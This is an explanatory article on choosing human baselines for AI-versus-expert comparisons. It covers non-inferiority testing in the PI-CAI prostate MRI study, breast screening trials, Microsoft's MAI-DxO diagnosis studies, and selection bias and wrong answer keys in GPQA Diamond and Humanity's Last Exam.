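The panel saw each man's age, prostate volume and PSA level (a blood marker for prostate cancer), as well as contrast-enhanced images that the AI did not get. But unlike the 18 radiologists who made the original readings, panel members could not see the patient's history or consult colleagues.

| Comparison | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, 400 scans | AUC 0.86 | AUC 0.91 |
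| Original readings, 1,000 scans | Specificity 69.0% | Specificity 68.9% |

In the comparison with the original readings, the researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity equalled the radiologists' 96.1%.

Saha and colleagues also report that, at the same sensitivity, the AI would have raised 50.4% fewer false alarms than the panel, or about 56 instead of 113 among the 267 men without significant cancer. This figure probably overstates the AI's advantage, because averaging sensitivity and specificity across the panel understates the radiologists' skill. The AUC comparison avoids this problem by using each radiologist's own ratings.

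### Testing for "no worse"

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two scores are equal and asks whether the data contradict it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new system is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, which in PI-CAI was 0.05. It works like this:

1. Subtract the radiologists' score from the AI's.
2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. For a panel, this takes an MRMC analysis.
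3. If the lower end of the interval is above −0.05, the data rule out a shortfall as large as the margin, and the AI is non-inferior.
4. If the lower end is also above 0, the AI is superior.

The AI's AUC was 0.05 higher than the panel's and the lower end of the interval was 0.02, so it passed both tests.

The researchers can test for both non-inferiority and superiority without a correction, because the second test doesn't raise the chance of a false claim above 2.5%. If the AI is exactly as good as the radiologists, it is non-inferior, so the only possible false claim is superiority, and the chance of making it is 2.5%. If the AI is worse by the full margin, there is a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding it non-inferior. Any study that also finds it superior has already made that first error, so the total is still 2.5%.

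Researchers may also test for non-inferiority after a superiority test fails, but only if they set the margin beforehand. Otherwise they could look at the interval and pick a margin just wide enough to pass.

These invented intervals show the possible verdicts with a margin of 0.05:

| 95% interval for AI minus humans | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +0.02 to +0.08 | Superior |
| −0.04 to +0.04 | Non-inferior |
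| −0.04 to −0.01 | Non-inferior, but significantly worse |
| −0.08 to +0.06 | Inconclusive |

In a large study, a system can be both non-inferior and significantly worse. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish mammograms. At equal sensitivity, the AI's specificity was 97.5% and the radiologists' was 97.7%. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but much smaller than a margin of 5 points. It still amounts to roughly 500 more women called back for tests.

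The inconclusive case causes more trouble because authors often treat an interval that includes zero, meaning "no significant difference", as evidence of equality. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* reports AUCs of 0.763 for radiologists and 0.739 for a commercial AI system in 959 men, and its abstract describes the two as comparable because the p-value was 0.28. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.022, so the interval for the radiologists' lead runs from roughly −0.02 to +0.07. The true lead could therefore be larger than PI-CAI's margin.

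Papers that use the term "non-inferior" correctly can still report the wrong test. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* gives an AI system's AUC as 0.007 above the average of 18 radiologists, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.062, and calls this non-inferior with a p-value of 0.81. Such a p-value fits a test for a difference and is not evidence of non-inferiority. Non-inferiority depends on the interval's lower bound, which would only just pass with a margin of 0.05.

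### Why the abstract says "not confirmed"

PI-CAI's abstract states that non-inferiority "was not confirmed" in the comparison with the original readings, even though it gives the lower end of the interval for the difference in specificity as −0.04, which is inside the margin.

The study's protocol, Saha, Twilt and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI* (2022), set an unusual rule for non-inferiority to the panel, with two conditions. The lower end of the interval had to be above −0.05, and the AI's measured score also had to be higher than the radiologists'. Sayyid and Klaassen's account of the published paper gives the same two conditions for both comparisons. The AI failed the second condition against the original readings because its specificity was 0.1 points lower, a difference of one or two men.

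That condition defeats the purpose of a non-inferiority test, since an AI exactly as good as the radiologists would fail it about half the time. The same research group did not apply it in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024), which used the panel's readings to compare scans with and without contrast-enhanced images. Scans without contrast counted as non-inferior even though their AUC was 0.006 lower.

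By the usual definition, then, the AI was non-inferior to the original readings. But the wording has led to opposite reports of the result. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reported that the AI had not shown non-inferiority, while Sayyid and Klaassen called it non-inferior.

### How large a margin

A margin should be the largest loss that patients and doctors would accept in exchange for what the AI offers, such as faster or cheaper readings. It helps to express the margin as a number of patients. For example, a loss of 5 points of specificity means that five more of every 100 men without significant cancer are sent for a biopsy they don't need.

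PI-CAI's margin for the AUC is larger than the gap between the panel's experts and non-experts. Twilt and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.869 for the experts and 0.833 for the non-experts, a difference of 0.036. A system could therefore, in principle, be "non-inferior" to the experts and no better than the non-experts. This did not affect PI-CAI's main result, because the AI outscored both groups, but it would matter for a weaker system.

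Some studies use even wider margins. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* accepted a 10% difference and found its AI non-inferior with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team. With a margin of 0.05, a system that trails by 0.04 would need a standard error below about 0.005 to pass. PI-CAI's standard error was about three times as large with 400 scans, and the study with the 10% margin had 252 patients.

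Random errors in the reference standard can also help a weak system pass a non-inferiority test, because they pull both AUCs towards 0.5 and so shrink the gap between them. The smaller gap also makes superiority harder to show.

### Why the panel did worse than routine practice

The original readings had both higher sensitivity than the panel (96.1% against 89.4%) and higher specificity (69.0% against 57.7%), so a different threshold cannot explain the difference.

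Differences in the scans explain part of the gap between the panel and the original readings. The AI's AUC was 0.91 on the panel's 400 scans and 0.93 on all 1,000, so the 400 were probably somewhat harder. But the AI clearly beat the panel and only tied with the original readings, which suggests that the panel would have done worse than the original readings even on the same scans.

Sayyid and Klaassen suggest that the original radiologists benefited from patient histories, advice from colleagues and familiarity with their own hospital's way of scanning. The panel also worked in an online viewer instead of its usual software. But readers in a study can outperform those in routine practice, because volunteers may be unusually skilled or interested in the subject, they know that someone is measuring them, and they work without interruptions from phone calls.

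The comparison also favours the original readings. They determined which men had a biopsy and where the needle went, so if only the AI detected a tumour, doctors might never have sampled it and the AI's finding could count as a false alarm. The follow-up and the choice of patients both reduce this bias. Under the protocol, up to 40% of the test scans were to come from a study in which even men with normal scans had biopsies.

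A second PI-CAI panel shows how much a human score depends on the scans. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) recruited 61 readers to assess 360 other scans from the same collection. Only 56% of the readers were experts, yet the panel's average AUC was 0.882, compared with 0.853 for the first panel on the same type of images. The AI's AUC also rose, to 0.947, so these scans were probably easier. With the AI's help, the readers' average rose to 0.916, still below the AI alone.

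A developer who can choose the human baseline can therefore influence the result. PI-CAI's protocol listed 18 possible human comparisons for diagnosis alone, combining different levels of experience, thresholds and types of scan. With that many options, researchers need to name the main comparison in advance. In *Deep learning–assisted prostate cancer detection on bi-parametric MRI*, Huisman, who is also the last-named author on the PI-CAI paper, warns about weak baselines. He says experts at his own centre have an AUC of 0.90, while many AI papers report "experts" with 0.70 to 0.80. In one paper, he notes, the AI beat radiologists who scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

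Like PI-CAI's reader panel, experts in most AI benchmarks work alone, at a screen, on unfamiliar material. Such a baseline can support a claim about individual experts under those conditions. To claim that a model performs as well as a profession does in practice, evaluators need something like PI-CAI's original readings, such as past decisions that a team made with its usual information.

### Computer-aided detection in the clinic

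A program that does well in a study may also fail to help in practice, as older CAD programs for mammography did. The FDA approved the first one in 1998. In 2000, Warren Burhenne and colleagues reported that a CAD program had marked 77% of a set of visible cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for CAD, and most American clinics adopted it.

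The clinical results were disappointing. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared clinics' results before and after the introduction of CAD, and also compared these clinics with others that never introduced it. After CAD was introduced, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, but sensitivity did not increase significantly. Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined more than 600,000 digital mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

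Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the clinics may have affected the results. But false alarms are a plausible reason for the disappointing results. When only about five women in 1,000 have cancer, almost every mark a program makes is a false alarm. Radiologists who act on the marks call back more healthy women, and those who learn to ignore them lose the benefit. A study that counts how many missed cancers a program can mark does not measure how doctors respond to the marks.

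### The "average radiologist" in the follow-up study

The study that follows PI-CAI has to define an average radiologist for hospitals that took no part in the panel study. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test a newer AI system on 2,010 men from three trials in 12 countries. Depending on the trial, 33% to 67% of the men had a normal scan and no biopsy to confirm it, so the researchers cannot measure accuracy directly. They will measure how often the AI agrees with the diagnosis the men's own doctors reached, and compare this with how often a randomly chosen radiologist would agree with it.

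They estimate the second figure from the original panel. For each of the 400 scans, they take the share of readers who agreed with the diagnosis, and then average these shares. At the usual biopsy threshold, the average is 89.5% for men with significant cancer and 58.1% for men without. In a trial where 30% of the men have cancer, a random radiologist should therefore agree in

0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%

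of cases. The AI passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for its own agreement is above 62.5%, which allows a margin of 5 points.

This bar seems too low. The radiologists often disagree with the final diagnosis because they deliberately use a low threshold, since they would rather order an unnecessary biopsy than miss a cancer. The AI's threshold will instead balance sensitivity and specificity. In the protocol's simulation, a weak system with an AUC of 0.75 finds 64% of cancers at such a threshold but agrees with the diagnosis in 70.0% of cases. With the 476 men in one of the trials, the interval would extend about 4 points to either side, so this system would pass the main test, although the panel had an AUC of 0.86 and found 89% of cancers. The planned reports of sensitivity and specificity should show that such a system is weak.

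The bar also inherits the panel's handicap, since its members read without patient histories or advice from colleagues.

### AI as the second reader

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, others arbitrate, and some centres also arbitrate when both want to recall the woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if an AI system from Google replaced the second reader. They combined the first reader's past decisions with the AI's for 45,602 women and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate.

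After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. The interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 3.2 points, so the AI was non-inferior with the study's margin of 5 points. That margin was very generous for specificity, because a 5-point loss from the human readers' 96.5% would have raised false alarms from 3.5% to 8.5% of healthy women. But specificity with the AI was slightly higher, at 96.8%, and both sensitivity and specificity would have passed with a margin of 1 point.

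*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same system on its own on 115,973 mammograms, where it found 54.1% of the cancers and first readers found 43.7%. Arbitration removed most of this kind of advantage. Among women whose cancer was diagnosed only at the next screening round, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34.0%, compared with 12.8% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%.

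The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They sometimes had good reason to, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the tumour's location was known. Arbitration also offset some of the time saved. The number of arbitrations rose by 53%, and Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

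When researchers ran the system live at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, its scores differed enough from those in the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold.

### The Swedish randomised trial

Studies of past mammograms cannot show how AI changes what doctors do next or what happens to patients. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings.

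In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. The p-value was 0.052, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. When all the women were included, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without it, a significant difference, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

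A higher detection rate does not necessarily benefit patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. The reduction was not significant, but the trial was designed to test non-inferiority. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

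Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that radiologists found at screening. The published rates imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 1.6 with it. If the rate had been 1.8 in both groups, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the value of that part depends on how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. Most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

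Other trials of AI in breast screening used different human baselines. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI. It calculates a pooled detection ratio of 1.13 but advises against using it, because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

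## Tools and time for the human side: Microsoft's diagnosis studies

PI-CAI's panel read scans without patient histories or advice from colleagues, and the study could not show how much this lowered the radiologists' scores. Two versions of a Microsoft study give a better idea of how much such restrictions matter. In the 2025 preprint, doctors diagnosed 20% of very hard cases correctly without looking anything up. In the version published in Science in October 2026, doctors with reference materials got 36% right, and Microsoft's AI got 83%.

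### A simulated patient

The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 diagnostic puzzles that the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. An earlier test on the journal's cases, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), supplied a summary of the whole case at once and asked for ten possible diagnoses. That format doesn't test whether the doctor or AI would have thought to ask for the right information.

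A language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. It rejects vague requests, so a doctor has to order a specific blood test instead of "blood work". In pilot tests, doctors and models often asked for results that the published case did not contain. Answering "not available" would have hinted that they were on the wrong track, so the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result instead. Physicians who checked 508 of its answers flagged eight as possibly problematic, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

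A second language model, OpenAI's o3, grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's AI system also ran on o3, so the judge might have favoured answers that resembled its own. To check, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from humans. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of these they thought the judge had been too strict.

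The researchers also estimated what each diagnosis would cost. They counted each round of questions as a $300 visit. A language model matched each test order to a billing code, and the prices came from a large US health system.

The AI system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the costs and one checks the others' work.

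### Twenty-one doctors without a textbook

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window, with no limit on time or tests, and did not learn whether their diagnoses were right. On average, each completed 36 of the 56 most recent cases, in random order.

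The researchers banned search engines, chatbots and all other outside resources. The NEJM cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines add AI-written summaries that might give hints.

The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best of them scored 41%. MAI-DxO scored between 79.9% and 85.5%, depending on how much it could spend. Its scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only 56. The AI systems if anything did better on those 56, so the mismatch did not inflate the AI's lead.

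Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that 21 physicians are too few for broad conclusions. The preprint's significance tests don't address this, because they compare language models with and without the five-doctor arrangement. But a rough MRMC calculation is possible:

- **Physicians:** The top score among 21 people typically lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A best score of 41% therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points, which gives the average a standard error of 2.4 points.
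- **Cases:** With 56 cases, the choice of cases adds at most about 5.3 points of standard error to the physicians' average, and about the same to the AI's score.

Together, these give the 60-point gap a standard error of about 8 points, so chance cannot explain it, even with so few physicians.

Carvalho and colleagues' other, more serious objection is that the physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues as they would at work. Recruiting more physicians under the same rules would not have fixed this.

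### From 20% to 36%

The Science study kept the basic design, with one AI system again supplying information from the records and another judging the diagnoses, according to ICT&amp;health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The researchers added 325 emergency department admissions, which are more typical of everyday medicine. They also reported scores for physicians with and without reference materials, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), says these materials included textbooks and internet searches.

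| | 2025 preprint | 2026 Science study |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 17 in primary care, 4 hospital generalists | Mainly primary care and general internal medicine |
| Model behind the AI's main results | o3 | GPT-5 |
| NEJM cases, physicians without references | 19.9% | About 22% |
| NEJM cases, physicians with references | Not tested | 36.1% |
| NEJM cases, AI | 79.9 to 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Emergency cases, physicians | Not tested | 46.8% |
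| Emergency cases, AI | Not tested | 80.3% |

The human score on the NEJM cases rose by 16 points between the two versions. About 2 of these points appear even without references, so changes in the cases or participants probably had little effect overall, although two larger effects could have cancelled each other out. The other 14 points are the difference between physicians with references and those without.

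Chance differences in who joined each group are unlikely to explain the 14-point gap. If the groups were about as large as the preprint's and their members varied as much, chance would typically shift the difference by only 3 or 4 points. But some physicians may have found the published case itself, which the preprint's ban was meant to prevent. If so, physicians with references but without the answers would score somewhere between 22% and 36%. Few can have found the answers, since the group with internet access still got almost two thirds of its diagnoses wrong.

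Physicians with references also ordered more tests, or more expensive ones. Their average cost was $4,725 per case, according to DoNews, compared with $2,963 in the preprint. Nori and colleagues had found that higher spending tended to go with higher accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from more thorough testing. Reading about a disease could itself prompt a doctor to test for it.

References therefore raised the physicians' score by more than half but closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI. They changed the cost comparison more. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 83.2% cost $5,430 per case, more than the physicians with references spent. A version with a budget scored 80.9% and cost $2,241, less than half what those physicians spent. If the study had tested only physicians who spent as little as those in the preprint, the budget version's saving would have looked much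 smaller.

On the emergency cases, the physicians did better than on the NEJM cases and the AI did slightly worse, which reduced the gap from 47 points to 34. Nobody can find an ordinary patient's record with a search engine, so these cases also avoid the problem of published answers. But the physicians could not see or examine anyone in the simulation, so their 47% does not show how often doctors misdiagnose emergency patients in practice.

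### Equal or realistic conditions

A baseline can give people and the AI the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. If everyone starts with the same information, questions the same Gatekeeper and is scored by the same judge, a difference in scores should reflect a difference in ability. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* took this approach with ten physicians, from a new resident to a specialist with 15 years of experience. So did *AgentClinic*, which gave three physicians the same limit of 20 questions and measurements as the language models. The three physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. That range includes the scores of eight of the 11 models tested, so equal conditions are little help with a panel this small.

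The same rule can also affect people and models differently. A doctor can't consult textbooks when they are banned, but a language model has already learned from a great deal of medical text in training. The preprint's conditions were nominally the same for both, but they probably handicapped the physicians more.

The alternative is to let people work as they normally do. This is the right comparison for a hospital that wants to know whether an AI system would improve on its current practice. But it is harder to repeat elsewhere, and because normal practice combines many factors, the result does not show which of them made the difference.

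A realistic comparison needs realistic cases as well as realistic working conditions. None of the NEJM patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a serious disease in someone who did not have one. They also could not follow PI-CAI in using the original doctors' decisions as a baseline, because the published answers usually come from those doctors' own investigations, and the doctors would automatically score close to 100%.

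The better choice varies from one condition to another:

| Condition | Better aim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Realism, but without access to the answers | A closed-book test handicaps people more than models |
| Time | Realism | A minute of computing is not comparable to a minute of a doctor's work |
| Pay and effort | Realism | People should try as hard as they would for a patient |
| Practice with the interface | Equality | Neither side should lose points because of the format |
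| Specialism | Realism | The baseline should consist of people who would handle such cases |
| Permission to consult | Depends on the claim | A claim about individuals needs people working alone, and a claim about care needs teams |

In the preprint, the physicians had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about seven hours in total. In a hospital, doctors can think about a difficult patient for days. Asking the physicians to solve as many cases as possible *correctly*, with a bonus for each right answer, would have encouraged more care, whereas paying by the case would have encouraged less.

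Physicians who are used to talking to patients and colleagues should get at least a few practice cases in the chat window. Microsoft's developers had 248 cases to refine their system on before they ran it on the 56 test cases, and one of the system's five "doctors" checks that the names of medical tests are valid.

Nori and colleagues did not let physicians use chatbots because they wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, but they acknowledge that doctors are free to use them at work. A baseline that includes chatbots measures people and AI together. That is appropriate if a hospital's doctors already use them, but it can't show what people can do unaided.

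MAI-DxO imitates a team of five roles, while the physicians worked alone. This seemingly unfair difference explains little of the gap. GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the roles, so they added only about 4 points.

### Generalists or specialists

The most common objection to the Science study is about who took part. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors weren't specialists working together. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch made a similar point, because hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams.

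Nori and colleagues had already replied to this in the preprint. The NEJM cases cover too many fields for one doctor to master, and a cancer specialist would do little better than a generalist in most of the others. In their view, language models combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, which raises the question of whether to compare them with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. They add that the results are relevant to remote and poorly equipped places, where a generalist may be the only doctor available.

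This is a good argument against using one specialist for every case, but it doesn't justify using a generalist working alone. Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer, whom a primary care doctor would refer to an oncologist. In their test, a doctor who correctly suspected cancer and wanted to refer the patient would have had to guess the exact diagnosis, and a wrong guess would have scored zero.

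Giving each case to a specialist in the right field would make the test too easy, because a cardiologist who receives a case learns that the problem is probably the heart. A fairer design would start with a generalist who can refer the patient to any specialist. Suppose the generalist picks the right field in 90% of cases and the other patients never get a diagnosis. The specialists would then have to solve 92% of the cases that reach them to match the AI's 83%, and nobody knows whether they would.

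An AI system can outperform specialists in their own field. *LungDiag* compared a program for respiratory diseases with nine respiratory physicians on 110 patient records. For the most likely diagnosis, the program's F1 score was 0.745 and the best physician's was 0.541. But the physicians only read records, and the program was built for this group of diseases, so we can infer little about the NEJM cases from this result.

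The Science study supports the claim that Microsoft's AI is much better than individual generalists at diagnosing simulated patients, even when the generalists can look things up. That is close to the relevant comparison for a primary care doctor in a remote clinic. But Microsoft announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), and DoNews reports that the company wants future systems to surpass the best clinical teams. To test whether they do, it would need to include such teams in the baseline.

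In Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, real emergency patients will talk to the AI directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. At the same hospital, researchers have already tested an OpenAI model on past emergency cases at three stages, from the patient's arrival to admission. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

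## Questions selected by expert performance: GPQA Diamond

Some benchmark developers test a large pool of questions on people and keep only those with a certain pattern of answers. If the same answers then serve as the human baseline, the selection distorts it. This happened with GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. AI developers have often used GPQA to compare models with scientists.

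GPQA consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The "Google-proof" in its name means that a skilled person from another field should struggle to find the answer online. A specialist wrote each question, and another specialist in the same field answered it and suggested improvements. The writer then revised the question, and a third specialist answered it. Three skilled non-specialists also tried it with unrestricted access to the web. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, and the developers paid large bonuses for correct answers.

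The specialists scored 65% and the non-specialists 34%, according to LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results. For a quarter of the specialists' wrong answers, the specialist described a mistake they had made. Counting these answers as agreement with the question's writer raises the specialists' score to 74%.

Most comparisons use the 198 questions of the Diamond subset. To be included, a question needed correct answers from both specialists, or from one if the other had made a clear mistake. At most one of the three non-specialists could have answered it correctly. Specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond, below 100% only because of the clear mistakes, which must have affected about 74 of the 198 questions.

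### How selection changes the score

Suppose experts have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in half of a pool and a 40% chance for each question in the other half, so they average 65%. If two experts answer every question and the developers keep only the ones both got right, 81% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones remain.

| | Whole pool | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
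| The two experts whose answers decided the selection | 65% | 100% |
| New experts | 65% | 82% |

The new experts score above 65% because the selected set is easier, with 84% of its questions from the easier half. The other 18 points of the original experts' score are luck, because the developers kept the hard questions that those experts happened to get right.

Diamond's rule was less strict because it allowed for clear mistakes. Suppose experts in the example admit a mistake in a quarter of their wrong answers, and the developers also keep questions where one expert was right and the other admitted a mistake. The original experts then score 93% on the selected questions, and new experts score 78%.

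Selecting questions that non-experts failed lowers the non-expert score in the same way. People who guess at random among four options average 25%. If developers keep only the questions that at most one of three guessers got right, those three will average 17% on them, while three new guessers would still average 25%. Non-experts with a 34% chance on every question would average 20% on questions selected this way. The developers used both kinds of selection for Diamond, so the original scores exaggerate the gap between specialists and non-experts.

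The remedy is to finalize the question set and then test new people on it. A cheaper option is to select questions using one expert's answers and report only the other expert's score, so that luck in the first expert's answers doesn't affect the reported score.

### New experts on the same questions

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its model o1, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes a figure of 69.7% to the GPQA paper, but the figure is almost certainly OpenAI's, since the paper's own specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond and 65% on the whole pool.

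| Who answered the Diamond questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Specialists whose answers helped select them (2023) | 81.3% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI (2024) | 69.7% |
| o1, one attempt per question (2024) | 77.3% |

OpenAI announced that o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on these questions. o1 scored higher than the new experts but not higher than the original specialists. The new experts are the fairer comparison, because their answers were not used to select the questions. Selection may not explain the whole 12-point gap between the two groups, however. OpenAI did not state in the announcement how many experts it recruited, how it chose them or how long they had, so they may have been less skilled or less motivated than the original specialists.

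o1's lead of 7.6 points was also quite uncertain. If one expert answered each question, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to +16 points, even before allowing for differences between experts.

Models now beat both human baselines. On 1 September 2026, the highest score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking was 95.5%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 95.2%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. The choice of human baseline therefore no longer affects whether models are judged to outperform people on this benchmark, but it would matter for any new benchmark on which people and models score about the same.

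### When the answer key is wrong

A scientist who always gives the true answer will score below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the scientist will score 90%.

Wrong answers in the key distort scores most near this ceiling. Suppose one model truly gets 98% of questions right, another gets 90%, and neither ever gives the key's wrong answers. They would score 88% and 81%. The weaker model makes five times as many mistakes, but its recorded error rate is only 1.6 times as high. About 83% of the stronger model's recorded errors are correct answers that the key counts as wrong, compared with 4% for a model that truly gets 30% right.

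A wrong key can also reverse a ranking, because it rewards anyone who makes the same mistake as the question's author. Experts trained in the same field may well do so. Here is an invented test of 100 questions, ten of which have a wrong key:

| | Correct on the 90 sound questions | Same mistake as the author on the other 10 | Truly correct on the other 10 | Recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
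| Experts | 72 | 6 | 2 | 78% | 74% |
| Model | 76 | 1 | 8 | 77% | 84% |

Diamond's selection rule removes many such errors, since two specialists rarely both agree with a wrong answer, but it can't remove mistakes that specialists tend to share. According to LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI has estimated that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or 16, may be invalid. That would leave 182 valid questions. The top model's score of 95.5% means that 189 of its answers match the key, so if the estimate is right, it gave the expected answer to at least seven invalid questions.

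In one question on quantum computing, both the wording and a formula were wrong, but a physicist could still work out which option the question writer meant. A model may do the same, or it may be good at predicting question writers' mistakes or have seen the published answers in training. Small differences between models at this level are therefore weak evidence of which one knows more science.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

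Developers can also select questions by how models perform on them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, includes only questions that leading models failed. Unlike selecting questions that experts answered correctly, this tends to raise the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

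Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and a filter removes every question that models answer correctly. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never match the wrong keys, 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones remain, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. A careful review afterwards could catch the errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the full solution.

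Phan and colleagues' own audit found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was 18%, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found more errors. It noticed problems while testing its agent on the benchmark, then checked the questions with the agent and independent experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its main finding that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the audit covered 321 questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the verdict on the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

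In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only fixed the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, and many "uncertain" questions were too specialised for the reviewers to settle, so the almost three quarters of questions that were revised or left uncertain were not necessarily all wrong.

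The models' scores are a better guide to how many errors mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only benchmark. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the overall rise, the changed ones make up about 26% of the benchmark (10/38). Most of the other models' scores imply a similar share.

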